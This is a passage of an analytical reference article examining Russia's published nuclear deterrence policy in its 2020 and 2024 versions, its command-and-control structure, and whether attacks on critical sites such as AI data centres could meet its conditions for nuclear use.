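# Russia's nuclear thresholds and attacks on critical state infrastructure, including AI compute

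## Russia's published nuclear policy and how it works

Russia publishes a short list of conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Whether an attack on the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI) could meet any of them is an open question. There has been a real case to consider since October 2026, when drones hit data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search company, and Sber, its largest bank. The answer depends partly on the list's wording, and also on who wrote it, whom it binds, and how much outsiders can learn from it about what Russia would do in a war.

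The list is in the Basic Principles of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence, which President Vladimir Putin signed in June 2020 and replaced on 19 November 2024. Its English title varies because translators disagree about the Russian word *osnovy*. A footnote in the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a translation from the US Naval War College, lists "fundamentals", "foundations" and "basic principles", the last of which the Russian Foreign Ministry used in its English version of the 2020 text.

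Two of the five current conditions are most relevant to data centres. The critical-sites clause covers action against critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the nuclear forces' response. The conventional-aggression clause covers a non-nuclear attack that creates a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

### A planning paper, not a war plan

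The Basic Principles is officially a "strategic planning document" that reflects the state's views on nuclear deterrence, according to paragraph 1 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Paragraph 7 makes its provisions binding on every federal authority and other body involved in nuclear deterrence, which gives it more weight than a speech. It is not a statute, however. The president approved it by executive order, and paragraph 8 allows adjustments as external and internal conditions change. Putin replaced his first version after less than four and a half years.

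A state's declaratory policy is what it says in public about when it might use nuclear weapons. Russia keeps its war plans secret, including which weapons would go to which targets, on whose order, and in what sequence. Its published documents do refer to separate planning. Paragraph 23 of the 2010 doctrine, published on the Russian presidential website as *Text of newly-approved Russian military doctrine*, mentions a Plan for the Utilization of the Armed Forces. The equivalent in the 2014 doctrine is the Defense Plan. Paragraph 25 of the Basic Principles leaves the direct planning to the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control specialist and former Soviet air force officer, points out in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that none of the official nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has published its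 operational plans.

For a decade, Russia kept its policy paper on nuclear deterrence secret. On 5 February 2010, President Dmitri Medvedev signed a new military doctrine and a companion paper on nuclear deterrence covering the period to 2020, but he published only the doctrine, as the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov recorded at the time in *The New, 2010 Russian Military Doctrine*. A commentator for the International Relations and Security Network thought the classified paper was unlikely to explicitly contradict the public doctrine, which is plausible, though outsiders could not check. The government posted the 2020 text on its official legal portal, unlike its predecessor, according to TASS's *Putin approves Nuclear Deterrence Policy Framework* (2020). Bugos (2020), in *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, describes this as the first time Russia had consolidated its nuclear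 deterrence policy and released it.

The conditions in paragraph 19 make nuclear use possible without requiring it. The Foreign Ministry translates these as conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear employment, and the Russia Maritime Studies Institute as conditions "determining the possibility". In paragraph 18 Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, and under paragraph 20 the president decides whether to use them. A strike that plainly met a condition would therefore give the president a published justification for nuclear use but would not automatically trigger it.

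Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, reads the list more strongly, as conditions under which nuclear weapons "will (almost) definitely be used". Paragraph 5 gives this reading some support. It calls nuclear use an "extreme and compelled measure", and a translator's note in *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), from CNA, an American research organisation, explains that the Russian phrase implies an absence of choice. But that phrase concerns how Russia would justify nuclear use, while the operative sentence in paragraph 19 describes when use is possible. Sokov's reading fits an incoming missile attack much better than it fits the vaguer conditions.

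### Detection, command and retaliation

The critical-sites clause protects what the Russian text calls the "response actions" of the nuclear forces, meaning the steps by which Russia would detect an attack, pass orders and fire back. The fullest public description of these steps is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig. According to a note in the chapter, almost no information exists about the Russian command system, so the chapter is a guide to principles and not to present equipment.

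Russia's satellites first look for the heat of missile launches, and ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight and confirm the track. Ryabikhin estimates that the satellites give about a minute more warning than the radars. Russia has launched six satellites of its current type since 2015, and four of them may have been working in January 2026, according to *Early warning*, a page of the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project. Four can watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten. The same page lists working warning radars at ten stations in Russia and one in Belarus.

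The data flow to command centres, where computers determine whether they meet the criteria for a "missile attack" signal. If they do, the signal goes to the General Staff's central command post and to the Krokus terminals, which show senior officers the scale of the attack and where the warheads would land. A separate network, Kazbek, then connects the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each of the three has a portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase". The president first gives a preliminary command, which connects the system so that it can carry a launch order, and then gives the launch order with its authorising codes. The order and codes travel over several parallel channels to missile silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers.

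All of this may have to happen within a few minutes. In a launch on warning, Russia fires its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, while in a retaliatory strike it fires whatever survives the attack. Early attacks on command and communications could threaten both, and the chapter adds that a system this centralised might fail to respond if an attacker eliminated the central command post and the top leadership. A conventional attack on a radar or command bunker could therefore matter to nuclear planners far more than the physical damage would suggest.

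The false alarm of 1995 shows how nervous Russian officials can be on this point. Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for a missile from an American submarine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the operators alerted a duty general, who passed the alert to the highest levels, and Kazbek was activated. Officials may have feared that even a single missile could cause an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, and knock out Russia's command network ahead of a larger attack.

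Soviet engineers built a backup launch system, called Perimeter, in case the leadership was dead or unreachable. Special rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order for 20 to 50 minutes. The 2001 chapter finds no sign that the Soviet Union ever deployed an automatic version, although Western writers often describe Perimeter as a machine that fires by itself. Command posts can launch without a fresh order from the president if they have lost contact with him, sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and he gave permission in advance. A conventional strike on a data centre cannot meet the second condition, so any nuclear response to one would need a decision by living people.

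The chapter explains that the system will not carry a strategic launch order without a "missile attack" signal. If no missiles are coming, as in a Russian first use, staff at the General Staff's command post have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the president and the defence minister. Ryabikhin describes a similar check in the briefcases, where permission takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two terminals. So although Paragraph 20 gives the president sole authority, the equipment seems to require a second person's cooperation. Both accounts concern strategic forces, and the check may not work the same way for shorter-range nuclear weapons.

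The command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, is in a bunker 30 metres underground outside Moscow and has a computing centre attached. Ryabikhin also relays unconfirmed reports that Perimeter's central component runs on AI software. None of the parts of the command chain that he or the 2001 chapter describes is a commercial data centre.

### The conventional threshold, 2000 to 2014

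Before 2020, Russia set out its public nuclear threshold in its military doctrine, a broader document on war and defence. It has published four versions, in 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2014. Russia's Security Council controls the drafting, with input from the chief of the General Staff, and the president approves the final text, according to the Russia Strategic Initiative's *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022). The part that matters for data centres, the conditions for answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, has changed more than once.

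Russia's 1997 national security concept allowed first use of nuclear weapons only if the country's existence was under threat. The doctrine of April 2000, published in full in Arms Control Today's *Russia's Military Doctrine* (2000), loosened this by allowing nuclear use in response to large-scale conventional aggression "in situations critical to the national security of the Russian Federation". Such a situation can arise long before the state's existence is in danger. Sokov connects the phrase to the "Kosovo scenario". NATO had bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo, and Russia, at war in Chechnya, could imagine the same thing happening to itself.

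The 2010 doctrine went back to the stricter test, under which Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against conventional aggression only "when the very existence of the state is under threat". This surprised specialists because in October 2009 Nikolai Patrushev, secretary of the Security Council, had hinted that the new text might give nuclear weapons a role even in local wars, which have limited aims and affect only the countries fighting them. The final version kept nuclear weapons for regional and large-scale wars, and Sokov judged that it had tightened the criterion.

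In December 2014, months after the annexation of Crimea, Putin approved a new military doctrine that kept this test unchanged. The English text in Theatrum Belli's *The Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2014) reads "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". CNA notes that "in jeopardy" and "under threat" translate the same Russian phrase, so this wording is not a change from 2010. A commentator in The Moscow Times, who had feared something much worse, was relieved that the old formula remained.

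In 2020 Russia kept the test of a threat to the state's existence. In 2024 it replaced that test with a "critical threat" to sovereignty and/or territorial integrity, wording closer to the 2000 doctrine than to the 2010 one. The difference matters in a case like the one Sokov described in 2020, an attempt to return Crimea to Ukraine by force, which would threaten what Russia regards as its territorial integrity but not its existence.

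The older doctrines also make a distinction that bears on data centres. They rank a military danger, which might in time lead to a military threat, below the threat itself, where armed conflict is a real possibility. The 2010 and 2014 doctrines both list disruption of the strategic nuclear forces and missile warning systems as a threat, and disruption of the country's "information infrastructure" in the lower category, as an internal danger. Neither category was a condition for nuclear use, but the ranking suggests that Russian planners saw computer networks in general and nuclear command in particular as different kinds of target.

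### Why the wording stays vague

A state that wants to deter has a reason to be clear about its nuclear thresholds. Sokov cites Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose work shaped deterrence theory, for the argument that an opponent who does not know where a threshold is may cross it by mistake. Sokov thinks Russia's 2020 publication of its policy was also a reply to a Western debate over whether Russia planned to use a few nuclear weapons early in a conventional war to frighten the other side into stopping. *Russian Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* (2020), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the Russian document as primarily a warning against strengthening NATO's eastern flank.

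A state has an equally good reason not to be too clear, because an opponent that knows the exact threshold also knows how much it can do without risking a nuclear reply. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, writes that a state does not want to "authorize" everything below the threshold, but that nobody will believe a threat that covers too many cases. Few governments would believe that Russia would start a nuclear war over a data centre, and an explicit threat to do so might make the rest of the list look like a bluff.

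Russia has made part of this vagueness official. Paragraph 16(c) of the 2024 text names, as a principle of nuclear deterrence, "uncertainty for a potential adversary in terms of scale, time, and place" of possible nuclear use. Paragraph 15(d) of the 2020 text had the same principle. As worded, it does not cover whether a condition for nuclear use has been met. That is uncertain because the drafters left terms such as "critical threat" and "critically important" undefined, and because there is no list of protected sites.

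The Carnegie Moscow Center observed that the conventional-attack wording in Russia's doctrines mirrors American, British and French principles of the Cold War, when those countries kept the option of striking first because the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces. But Russian specialists doubted that ambiguity would work as well for Russia. The Russian International Affairs Council was concerned that the uncertainty in the Basic Principles would add little to deterrence and would help others portray Russia as aggressive.

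## The 2020 text: attacks on critical state and military sites

The version of the Basic Principles that Putin signed on 2 June 2020 had four conditions for possible nuclear use, all in paragraph 19.

| Paragraph | Condition in the 2020 text | Already in the 2014 military doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| 19(a) | Reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies | No |
| 19(b) | Use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the territory of Russia or its allies | Yes |
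| 19(c) | Adversary action on critically important state or military sites whose disabling will disrupt the nuclear forces' response | No |
| 19(d) | Conventional aggression that threatens the very existence of the state | Yes |

As Bugos noted, conditions (a) and (c) had not appeared in the doctrines of 2000, 2010 or 2014. Neither was a surprise, however. Oliker (2020), in *New Document Consolidates Russia's Nuclear Policy in One Place*, points out that Putin had already talked about launching on warning of a missile attack, and that specialists had often assumed an attack on Russia's nuclear command could bring a nuclear reply. In 2020 Russia confirmed both in an official document.

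A ballistic missile aimed at a warehouse would meet condition (a) as easily as one aimed at a missile silo, whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (Air Force Times, 2020) reports an August 2020 article in the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* by two General Staff officers, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin. They explained that Russia cannot tell a conventional ballistic missile from a nuclear one in flight and will treat any attacking missile as nuclear. Semenov (2020), in *Retaliation Inevitable*, reads the condition as a warning to the United States about its new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. He could not tell whether a mass launch of cruise missiles would bring the same response. Sokov found it odd that the condition omitted cruise missiles, because in Soviet times such a launch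 would have been a trigger. The condition also omitted drones, and Russia dealt with both in the air-attack clause of 2024.

Condition (c), the critical-sites clause, works the other way round. It depends on what the adversary attacks, and the weapon hardly matters.

### The Russian wording

Published translations of the clause differ at several points that determine its scope. Russia kept the Russian wording unchanged in 2024, so a close reading of the 2020 clause still applies.

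The 2020 decree opens condition (c) with *vozdeystviye*, a general noun for acting on something or affecting it. The English version that most analysts quoted has "attack". CNA chose "adversary actions affecting", and the Russia Maritime Studies Institute chose "strike" when it translated the identical clause in the 2024 text. "Strike" is the hardest to defend because Russian has an ordinary word for it, *udar*, which the drafters used in paragraph 14 of the 2020 text when referring to systems that warn of a nuclear missile strike. They also mentioned weapons in conditions (b) and (d) but not in (c). Under this wording, an adversary could meet the condition by sabotage, jamming or hacking as well as with a missile.

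The action has to come from an "adversary", which paragraph 19 does not define. Paragraph 13 directs Russia's nuclear deterrence at states and military coalitions, which suggests that the drafters had governments in mind. A criminal gang that broke into a military network for its own reasons would be a doubtful case.

The text calls the protected places *obyekty*, which most translators render as "sites" and CNA as "objects". In military Russian the word normally means an installation or facility, though it might include a satellite. Conditions (a) and (b) refer to Russian territory, while (c) refers to sites "of the Russian Federation", so Russia's warning radar in Belarus seems to qualify under (c).

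These sites must be "critically important" and either "state" or "military", but the drafters defined none of these terms. Semenov looked for guidance in paragraph 14(b) of the 2014 doctrine, which concerns interference with state and military command systems, the strategic nuclear forces, early warning, space monitoring, warhead storage, nuclear energy, and the chemical, pharmaceutical and medical industries. That paragraph is a reasonable guide to what Russian planners consider important, but it cannot be a list of what the clause protects, because launching a missile does not require a working pharmaceutical plant. "State" is also ambiguous, since the Russian adjective can describe something the state owns or something that serves it. A private company's building fits neither "state" nor "military" well unless the government or the armed forces rely on it.

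The rest of the clause limits it to sites whose disabling "will lead to" (*privedet k*) the *sryv* of the nuclear forces' response. CNA translates the verb as "could lead to", but the Russian is in the plain future tense. Russians use *sryv* for the collapse of talks or the failure of a plan. The commonly quoted English version has "undermine", which is much weaker. An American defence official came closer with "failure" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putin Nuclear Retaliation Statement Seen As Nothing New by Pentagon*. The Russian wording therefore covers only sites that the response cannot do without. Under "could" and "undermine", the loss of almost any warning radar would be enough, since it would make the response a little worse.

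Even a failed attack would fit the wording if the targeted site were one whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. In the Russian sentence, the pronoun "which" is plural, so the condition about disrupting the response can refer only to the sites and not to the adversary's action. The phrase for disabling, *vyvod iz stroya*, means putting something out of action, which does not require physical destruction. Oliker instead applies the condition to the attack, paraphrasing it as actions "that could undermine Russia's capacity for nuclear retaliation". Her reading makes more practical sense, since a president whose forces still work has less reason to use them, but the Russian grammar does not support it.

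"Response actions" is also ambiguous. It could mean launch on warning, a strike after the enemy's warheads have landed, or both. In *Decoding Russia's Official Nuclear Deterrence Paper* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), Dmitri Trenin describes launch on warning as Russia's basic response to a nuclear attack. He adds that many Russian experts think it too risky, because warning systems can malfunction, and believe that a later strike would still annihilate the attacker. If they are right, Russia could lose some of its radars and still respond. Sokov thinks too little of the Russian arsenal would survive a first strike for Russia to retaliate this way, which would make the warning system indispensable.

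It is also unclear which nuclear forces the drafters meant. The Russian International Affairs Council consulted eight specialists in 2020, and two of them, Konstantin Bogdanov and Alexey Stepanov, observed that the document does not limit the clause to strategic forces (Bogdanov, Topychkanov and colleagues). If shorter-range weapons count, the clause might also cover attacks on a regional airfield or warhead depot.

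Paragraph 17 may add a further limit. It reserves Russia's right to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks with weapons of mass destruction and to conventional aggression that threatens the state's existence. An attack on a command bunker might be neither. Oliker reconciles the two paragraphs by reading the document as allowing first use only against an existential threat "to Russia or to its deterrent". On that view, an attack falls under the clause only if it puts Russia's ability to retaliate at risk, which fits the strong Russian noun.

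### Summaries that leave out the condition

Many readers first saw the clause in press reports that left out its second half. On the day Russia published the policy, the Associated Press story *New Russian policy allows use of atomic weapons against non-nuclear strike* (Military Times, 2020) reported that it allowed Putin to use atomic weapons in response to a conventional strike on "critical government and military infrastructure". Two days later, China Daily's *Russia seeks to counter space threats* (Ren, 2020) gave almost the same account. The Moscow Times (2020) kept the policy's broader word "action" but also ended the clause at "critical Russian state or military facilities".

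Shortened this way, the clause would cover bridges, ministries, refineries, central bank offices and large data centres, which are all critical infrastructure in the everyday sense. A single cruise missile or drone strike on any of them would then give Russia a published justification for nuclear use. The full clause excludes nearly all of these sites. The short version also makes little sense next to condition (d), which requires conventional aggression to threaten the existence of the state. Russia would have no reason to include that requirement if a conventional strike on any important government building were enough.

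Specialists also loosened the clause. Polina Sinovets, writing for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, describes the "red line" as an attack on critical sites "or a disruption" that would undermine the nuclear response. With that "or", an attack on a critical site seems enough by itself. She then asks whether NATO would cross the line by breaking through the zone that Russia's forces try to close to others in the Black Sea. Under the full clause, NATO would cross it only if the ships, missiles or radars it destroyed were essential to nuclear retaliation, which is unlikely for most of them. PISM was broader still, warning that Russia might decide to use nuclear weapons if "state functions fail because of an external attack". That could describe the conventional-aggression clause at its most extreme, but it describes this one poorly.

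### Five possible targets

The clause fits the General Staff's central command post better than any other target, because strategic launch orders depend on a signal handled there. Whether an attack on it would qualify depends on whether a reserve post could take over in time. Perimeter exists for this emergency, so even this attack might not qualify. Oliker suggests that an attack on the leadership might also qualify, which is plausible because the president apparently cannot launch without a second person's cooperation. The headquarters of a Russian army group fighting in Ukraine is also a very important command post, but the nuclear forces could respond without it.

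Early-warning radars are harder to judge. They are plainly military, and *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Stefanovich, 2020) includes early-warning systems among the sites that specialists commonly understand as critical, along with command posts, the nuclear battle-management system and the nuclear forces' infrastructure. But losing one radar would not necessarily disrupt Russia's nuclear response. That would depend on whether neighbouring radars or satellites cover the same direction, whether a nuclear power is likely to fire from there, and whether Russia intends to launch before the warheads land. Russia probably has too few warning satellites for reliable detection, so the radars have limited backup. Ukraine struck such radars with drones in 2024.

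How the text applies to a military communications hub depends on whether the hub carries launch orders. Those orders travel over several parallel channels, so losing one hub would rarely stop them all. The danger comes from hubs that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker trying to disrupt an air campaign might not know that the hub also relays orders to submarines, and Russian officers might not know that cutting the submarine link was unintended.

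The power grid is critically important by any ordinary standard, and nuclear energy is on the list that Semenov took from the 2014 doctrine. Whether the clause covers the grid depends on whether command posts, radars and transmitters can run without it. A bunker designed to work through a nuclear war is very unlikely to rely on the public supply, so an ordinary blackout almost certainly falls outside the clause. A long blackout that exhausted the fuel for backup generators at several nuclear sites would be a closer case.

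Stefanovich calls the Russian clause's wording similar to that of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, which named attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems as "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". But the American definition was broader. It also included attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies and its partners, with no link to nuclear forces. The Russian clause has no equivalent to this provision, under which a devastating attack on an American power grid could have qualified.

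The clause would not cover the finance ministry, even though it is a state site that Russian officials might well call critically important, because nothing in the nuclear response passes through it. The defence ministry is a stronger candidate because the minister holds one of the three terminals, but the terminals are portable and the minister can leave. The building itself would fall under the clause only if it housed part of the command system. The same condition applies to a data centre, however valuable its computers are to the economy.

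### Cyberattack and sabotage

In July 2020 Stefanovich wrote that the clause effectively covered "any interference of any kind" that would undermine retaliation, and that there was a wide consensus among Russian experts that this included cyber threats. The panel of comments by Bogdanov and colleagues partly supports him. Vitaly Kabernik, a military analyst at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, reads "actions" as legitimising a response to sabotage, including operations in cyberspace. Natalia Romashkina, head of an information security department at IMEMO, another Moscow institute, takes the wording to address cyberattacks on nuclear forces and their supporting facilities. But two other panellists, Andrey Baklitskiy and Alexander Yermakov, describe the clause as a reply to conventional attack and do not mention hacking. This does not mean they reject the cyber reading,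 but it suggests that not every Russian specialist thought first of cyberattack when reading the text.

Commentators outside Russia commonly read the clause as covering more than conventional strikes. Oliker gives a cyberattack on command and control as an example of what could qualify. Trenin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also thought the clause might refer to cyberattacks that disable strategic command systems. The American official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine added electromagnetic pulse to the possibilities. Sokov gives the main narrow reading, describing the condition as a conventional strike on nuclear forces and their command systems, in which American precision weapons destroy missile launchers and command centres. The Russian noun and the absence of any named weapon both support the broader reading.

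Semenov explains the clause's broad reach as a response to "left of launch", an American concept of disabling an enemy's missiles before launch by attacking launchers, depots and command systems. Such operations would rely heavily on hacking and electronic warfare, and the United States might begin them before a war had started. The concept mainly concerned regional opponents, but Semenov did not rule out its use against strategic forces.

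Romashkina justifies the wording partly by claiming that American, British and French documents clearly allow nuclear use in response to malicious acts in the information sphere, but this goes too far. Stefanovich found no sign that Britain counted cyberattacks on its nuclear systems among the extreme threats that its nuclear weapons deter, and he describes France's "vital interests" as deliberately ambiguous. The Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group with American, German and Russian members, says only that France, Britain and China acknowledge links between the nuclear and cyber fields. Of the three Western states, the United States had the clearest parallel to the Russian clause.

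The clause is much harder to apply to a cyberattack than to a missile strike. Stepanov complains that the document leaves unclear what kind of attack is meant and how Russia would attribute it. A drone strike on a radar leaves visible damage, but a command network that stops working may have been hacked or may just have failed. Stefanovich adds that spies and saboteurs use nearly identical tools. An intruder who only reads data from a command network has arguably not "acted on" the site, since nothing stops working. But Russian operators who find the intruder cannot tell whether the same access will later be used to shut the network down, and in a crisis they might assume it will.

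Stefanovich proposed that the five official nuclear-weapon states issue a joint statement on the consequences of interfering with one another's nuclear command, and try to define which parts of their nuclear systems should be off limits. Such a definition would have supplied the list of protected sites that the Russian document lacks. He did not expect quick progress, because accusations of election meddling and espionage had made the subject politically difficult to discuss.

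### Whether the threat was credible

Sokov called the scenario behind the clause, an American conventional strike that destroys Russia's missiles and command centres, "far-fetched" and thought its inclusion in the document questionable. But Yermakov thought Russia needed to state this condition openly because the non-nuclear hypersonic missiles being developed leave very little time to react. Baklitskiy went further and praised Russia for finally presenting "a coherent and plausible strategy" for nuclear use. Kabernik, however, thought the clause, like several other provisions, showed that Russian planners were worried about how well their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

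These views can be reconciled, because Sokov was judging how likely such an attack was, while Kabernik was explaining why planners feared it. An unlikely attack can still justify a condition for nuclear use if it would leave Russia unable to retaliate. Both men, however, had in mind a large attack by a nuclear power. None of the specialists discussed the kind of attack Russia has actually faced, in which a non-nuclear neighbour damages one radar or a few bombers with cheap drones.

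Analysts also disagreed about the scale of the nuclear response. Earlier doctrines had promised damage in proportion to the attack. Paragraph 10 of the 2020 text refers to "unacceptable damage", which Sokov reads as a threat of massive retaliation for any provocation and considers hardly credible. Bogdanov notes that the document does not set the scale of the response, and infers that Russia was prepared to use nuclear weapons in a limited way to control escalation. A limited strike would be a more credible response to the loss of a command post than an all-out attack on the United States, but a president would also find it easier to order.

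## The 2024 text: critical threats to sovereignty

In November 2024 Russia left the critical-sites clause unchanged but rewrote much of the text around it. The biggest change was to the conventional-aggression clause, which had required a threat to the state's existence and now requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

### From Putin's preview to the decree

For two years before he changed the policy, Putin had talked as if it already allowed nuclear use in response to threats to sovereignty. In September 2022, announcing a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine, he said Russia would use every weapon it had if its territorial integrity came under threat. A month later he told the Valdai Club, a forum of Russian and foreign experts, that the doctrine allowed nuclear use to protect sovereignty and territorial integrity. Minic (2025), in *Russia’s Nuclear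 Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, collects these remarks and thinks Putin was compensating for a declared threshold that everyone knew to be very high. The 2020 text mentioned sovereignty and territorial integrity only in paragraph 4, as things the policy protects, and did not list threats to them among the conditions for nuclear use in paragraph 19.

Simon Saradzhyan of Harvard's Belfer Center counted at least 11 occasions after the 2022 invasion on which Putin or his senior officials claimed that a threat to territorial integrity could lead to nuclear use, and 12 on which they said the same of a threat to sovereignty. He concluded that they were preparing the ground for a new text. But in October 2023 Putin told the Valdai Club that there were only two grounds for nuclear use, a nuclear attack and a threat to the state's existence, and that he saw no need to change the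 doctrine.

Putin previewed the changes on 25 September 2024, at the Security Council's standing conference on nuclear deterrence. According to TASS, the conference had not met for more than a year and normally meets in private, but the Kremlin made Putin's address public. Interfax's *Putin says necessary to adapt strategic planning documents to current situation* lists the finance minister, the heads of two intelligence services and the chiefs of the state space and nuclear corporations among those present. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that Putin attributed the changes to a yearlong analysis by specialists from several ministries. If so, the work began around the time he told the Valdai Club that he saw no need for changes.

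The revision also began well before Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and before Washington let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia that November. Minic thinks both events probably sped it up. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, agrees that the revision was already under way, but suspects that Russia rushed it out after the American decision. Putin signed the decree on 19 November, two days after news of that decision. The decree cancelled the 2020 order and took effect the same day, according to the Kremlin announcement translated in MEMRI's *Russian President Putin Signs Executive Order Approving Basic Principles*.

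### What Russia changed

| Subject | 2020 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional aggression | 19(d): aggression against Russia that threatens the very existence of the state | 19(d): aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a critical threat to their sovereignty and/or territorial integrity |
| Air attack | 19(a): ballistic missiles only | 19(a) unchanged; new 19(e): reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial vehicles that cross the Russian border |
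| Weapons of mass destruction | 19(b): use against the territory of Russia or its allies | 19(b): also use against Russian forces or facilities abroad |
| Critical sites | 19(c) | 19(c), with the same Russian wording |
| Belarus | Not named; covered as an ally under 19(a) and 19(b) | Named; also covered against conventional aggression |
| Coalitions | No provision | Paragraph 10: aggression by one member is aggression by the whole coalition |
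| Non-nuclear attackers with nuclear backers | No provision | Paragraph 11: their aggression is a joint attack |
| States that lend their territory | Paragraph 14: Russia "takes into account" an adversary's weapons there | Paragraph 9: Russia directs nuclear deterrence at these states too |
| Military risks | Paragraph 12: six | Paragraph 15: ten, including growing alliances near Russia (f), isolation of Russian territory (g), attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities (h) and large exercises near the border (i) |

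Several smaller edits point the same way, though none adds a ground for nuclear use. In 2020 Russia called nuclear weapons "exclusively" a means of deterrence, and in 2024 it dropped that word. It also removed compliance with arms control obligations from its principles of deterrence, and it now promises to keep its nuclear forces at a "sufficient" level rather than a "minimally sufficient" one.

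Belarus gained the most protection. The 2020 text did not cover Russia's allies against a purely conventional attack, and the 2024 text extends that cover only to Belarus, which Russia had long counted as an ally. Putin said in September that he had agreed this with the Belarusian president. Russia says it has also stationed shorter-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. Grajewski connects this with the new principle, in paragraph 16(g), of centralised command over nuclear weapons outside Russian territory, which leaves decisions on their use to Moscow.

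### One Russian clause, two English versions

The critical-sites clause differs between the 2020 and 2024 texts only in English translation. Most English versions of the 2020 text have "sites", while the Russian Foreign Ministry's English version of the 2024 text has "elements of critically important state or military infrastructure".

The Russian wording of the clause is identical in the 2020 and 2024 decrees. Both refer to adversary action against *kriticheski vazhnye gosudarstvennye ili voyennye obyekty* (critically important state or military sites), with the same condition about disrupting the nuclear response. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute prints the 2024 Russian text after its own translation. Saradzhyan's side-by-side comparison gives the same English for both years, and Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*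 marks the clause as carried over.

The word "infrastructure" in 19(c) therefore comes from the translators. The drafters wrote *obyekty* there, although they used *infrastruktura* twice in paragraph 15, for military infrastructure that supports nuclear delivery systems and for alliance infrastructure near Russia's borders. The Foreign Ministry translated *obyekty* as "facilities" in 15(h) and 19(b), but as "elements of infrastructure" in 19(c).

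Many governments describe data centres as critical infrastructure, so readers of the English text could connect its phrase "critical threat" with attacks on them. The Russian wording supports that connection less strongly.

### Risks and conditions

Paragraph 15, in the part of the decree on the essence of deterrence, lists "military risks" (*opasnosti*, the "dangers" that the older military doctrines ranked below threats). The conditions for nuclear use are in a separate part. Pyotr Topychkanov of IMEMO makes the same distinction in a panel of comments by Russian specialists (Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues), writing that the dangers "in themselves are not a reason to use nuclear weapons".

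A listed danger cannot by itself be grounds for nuclear use, because Russia would then have had a published ground for nuclear war every day since it issued the decree. The first entry is a potential adversary's possession of nuclear weapons that it could use against Russia, which has been true of the United States since the 1940s. Another is the planning of large military exercises near Russia's borders, which NATO does routinely. Grajewski blurs the point when she describes the entries as dangers "that might necessitate a nuclear response". Under the text, a danger would first have to turn into an attack, the attack would have to meet a condition in paragraph 19, and the president would then have to decide to use nuclear weapons.

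Two of the new entries concern attacks on places inside Russia. One of them, paragraph 15(g), covers actions that aim to isolate part of Russian territory, including by blocking "vital transport communications". Oleg Krivolapov, of Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies, takes this as a warning against cutting off Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. Minic agrees and thinks the drafters may also have had Kursk in mind. The Russian word translated as "communications" here means roads, railways and sea lanes. Applying 15(g) to severed data links would therefore mean relying on the general word "isolating", which is a stretch for an entry about blockades.

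Paragraph 15(h) covers actions that aim to hit environmentally hazardous facilities and may cause technological, ecological or social disasters. Krivolapov has nuclear and hydroelectric power plants in mind. Losing a data centre that ran payments or emergency calls might well cause what an official would call a social disaster, but 15(h) also requires the facility itself to be environmentally hazardous. Data centres have diesel tanks and large batteries, though so do hospitals, and nobody would class a hospital with a nuclear power plant.

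A strike on a nuclear power plant is the clearest case of a risk listed in paragraph 15 that could meet a condition for nuclear use in paragraph 19. If the strike made a region uninhabitable, Russia could argue that conventional aggression had critically threatened its territorial integrity. The legal ground for a nuclear response would then be 19(d), and 15(h) would only show that Russia had worried about such an attack beforehand.

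### Coalitions and joint attacks

Paragraphs 10 and 11 are not conditions for nuclear use either. They concern whom Russia would hold responsible for an attack.

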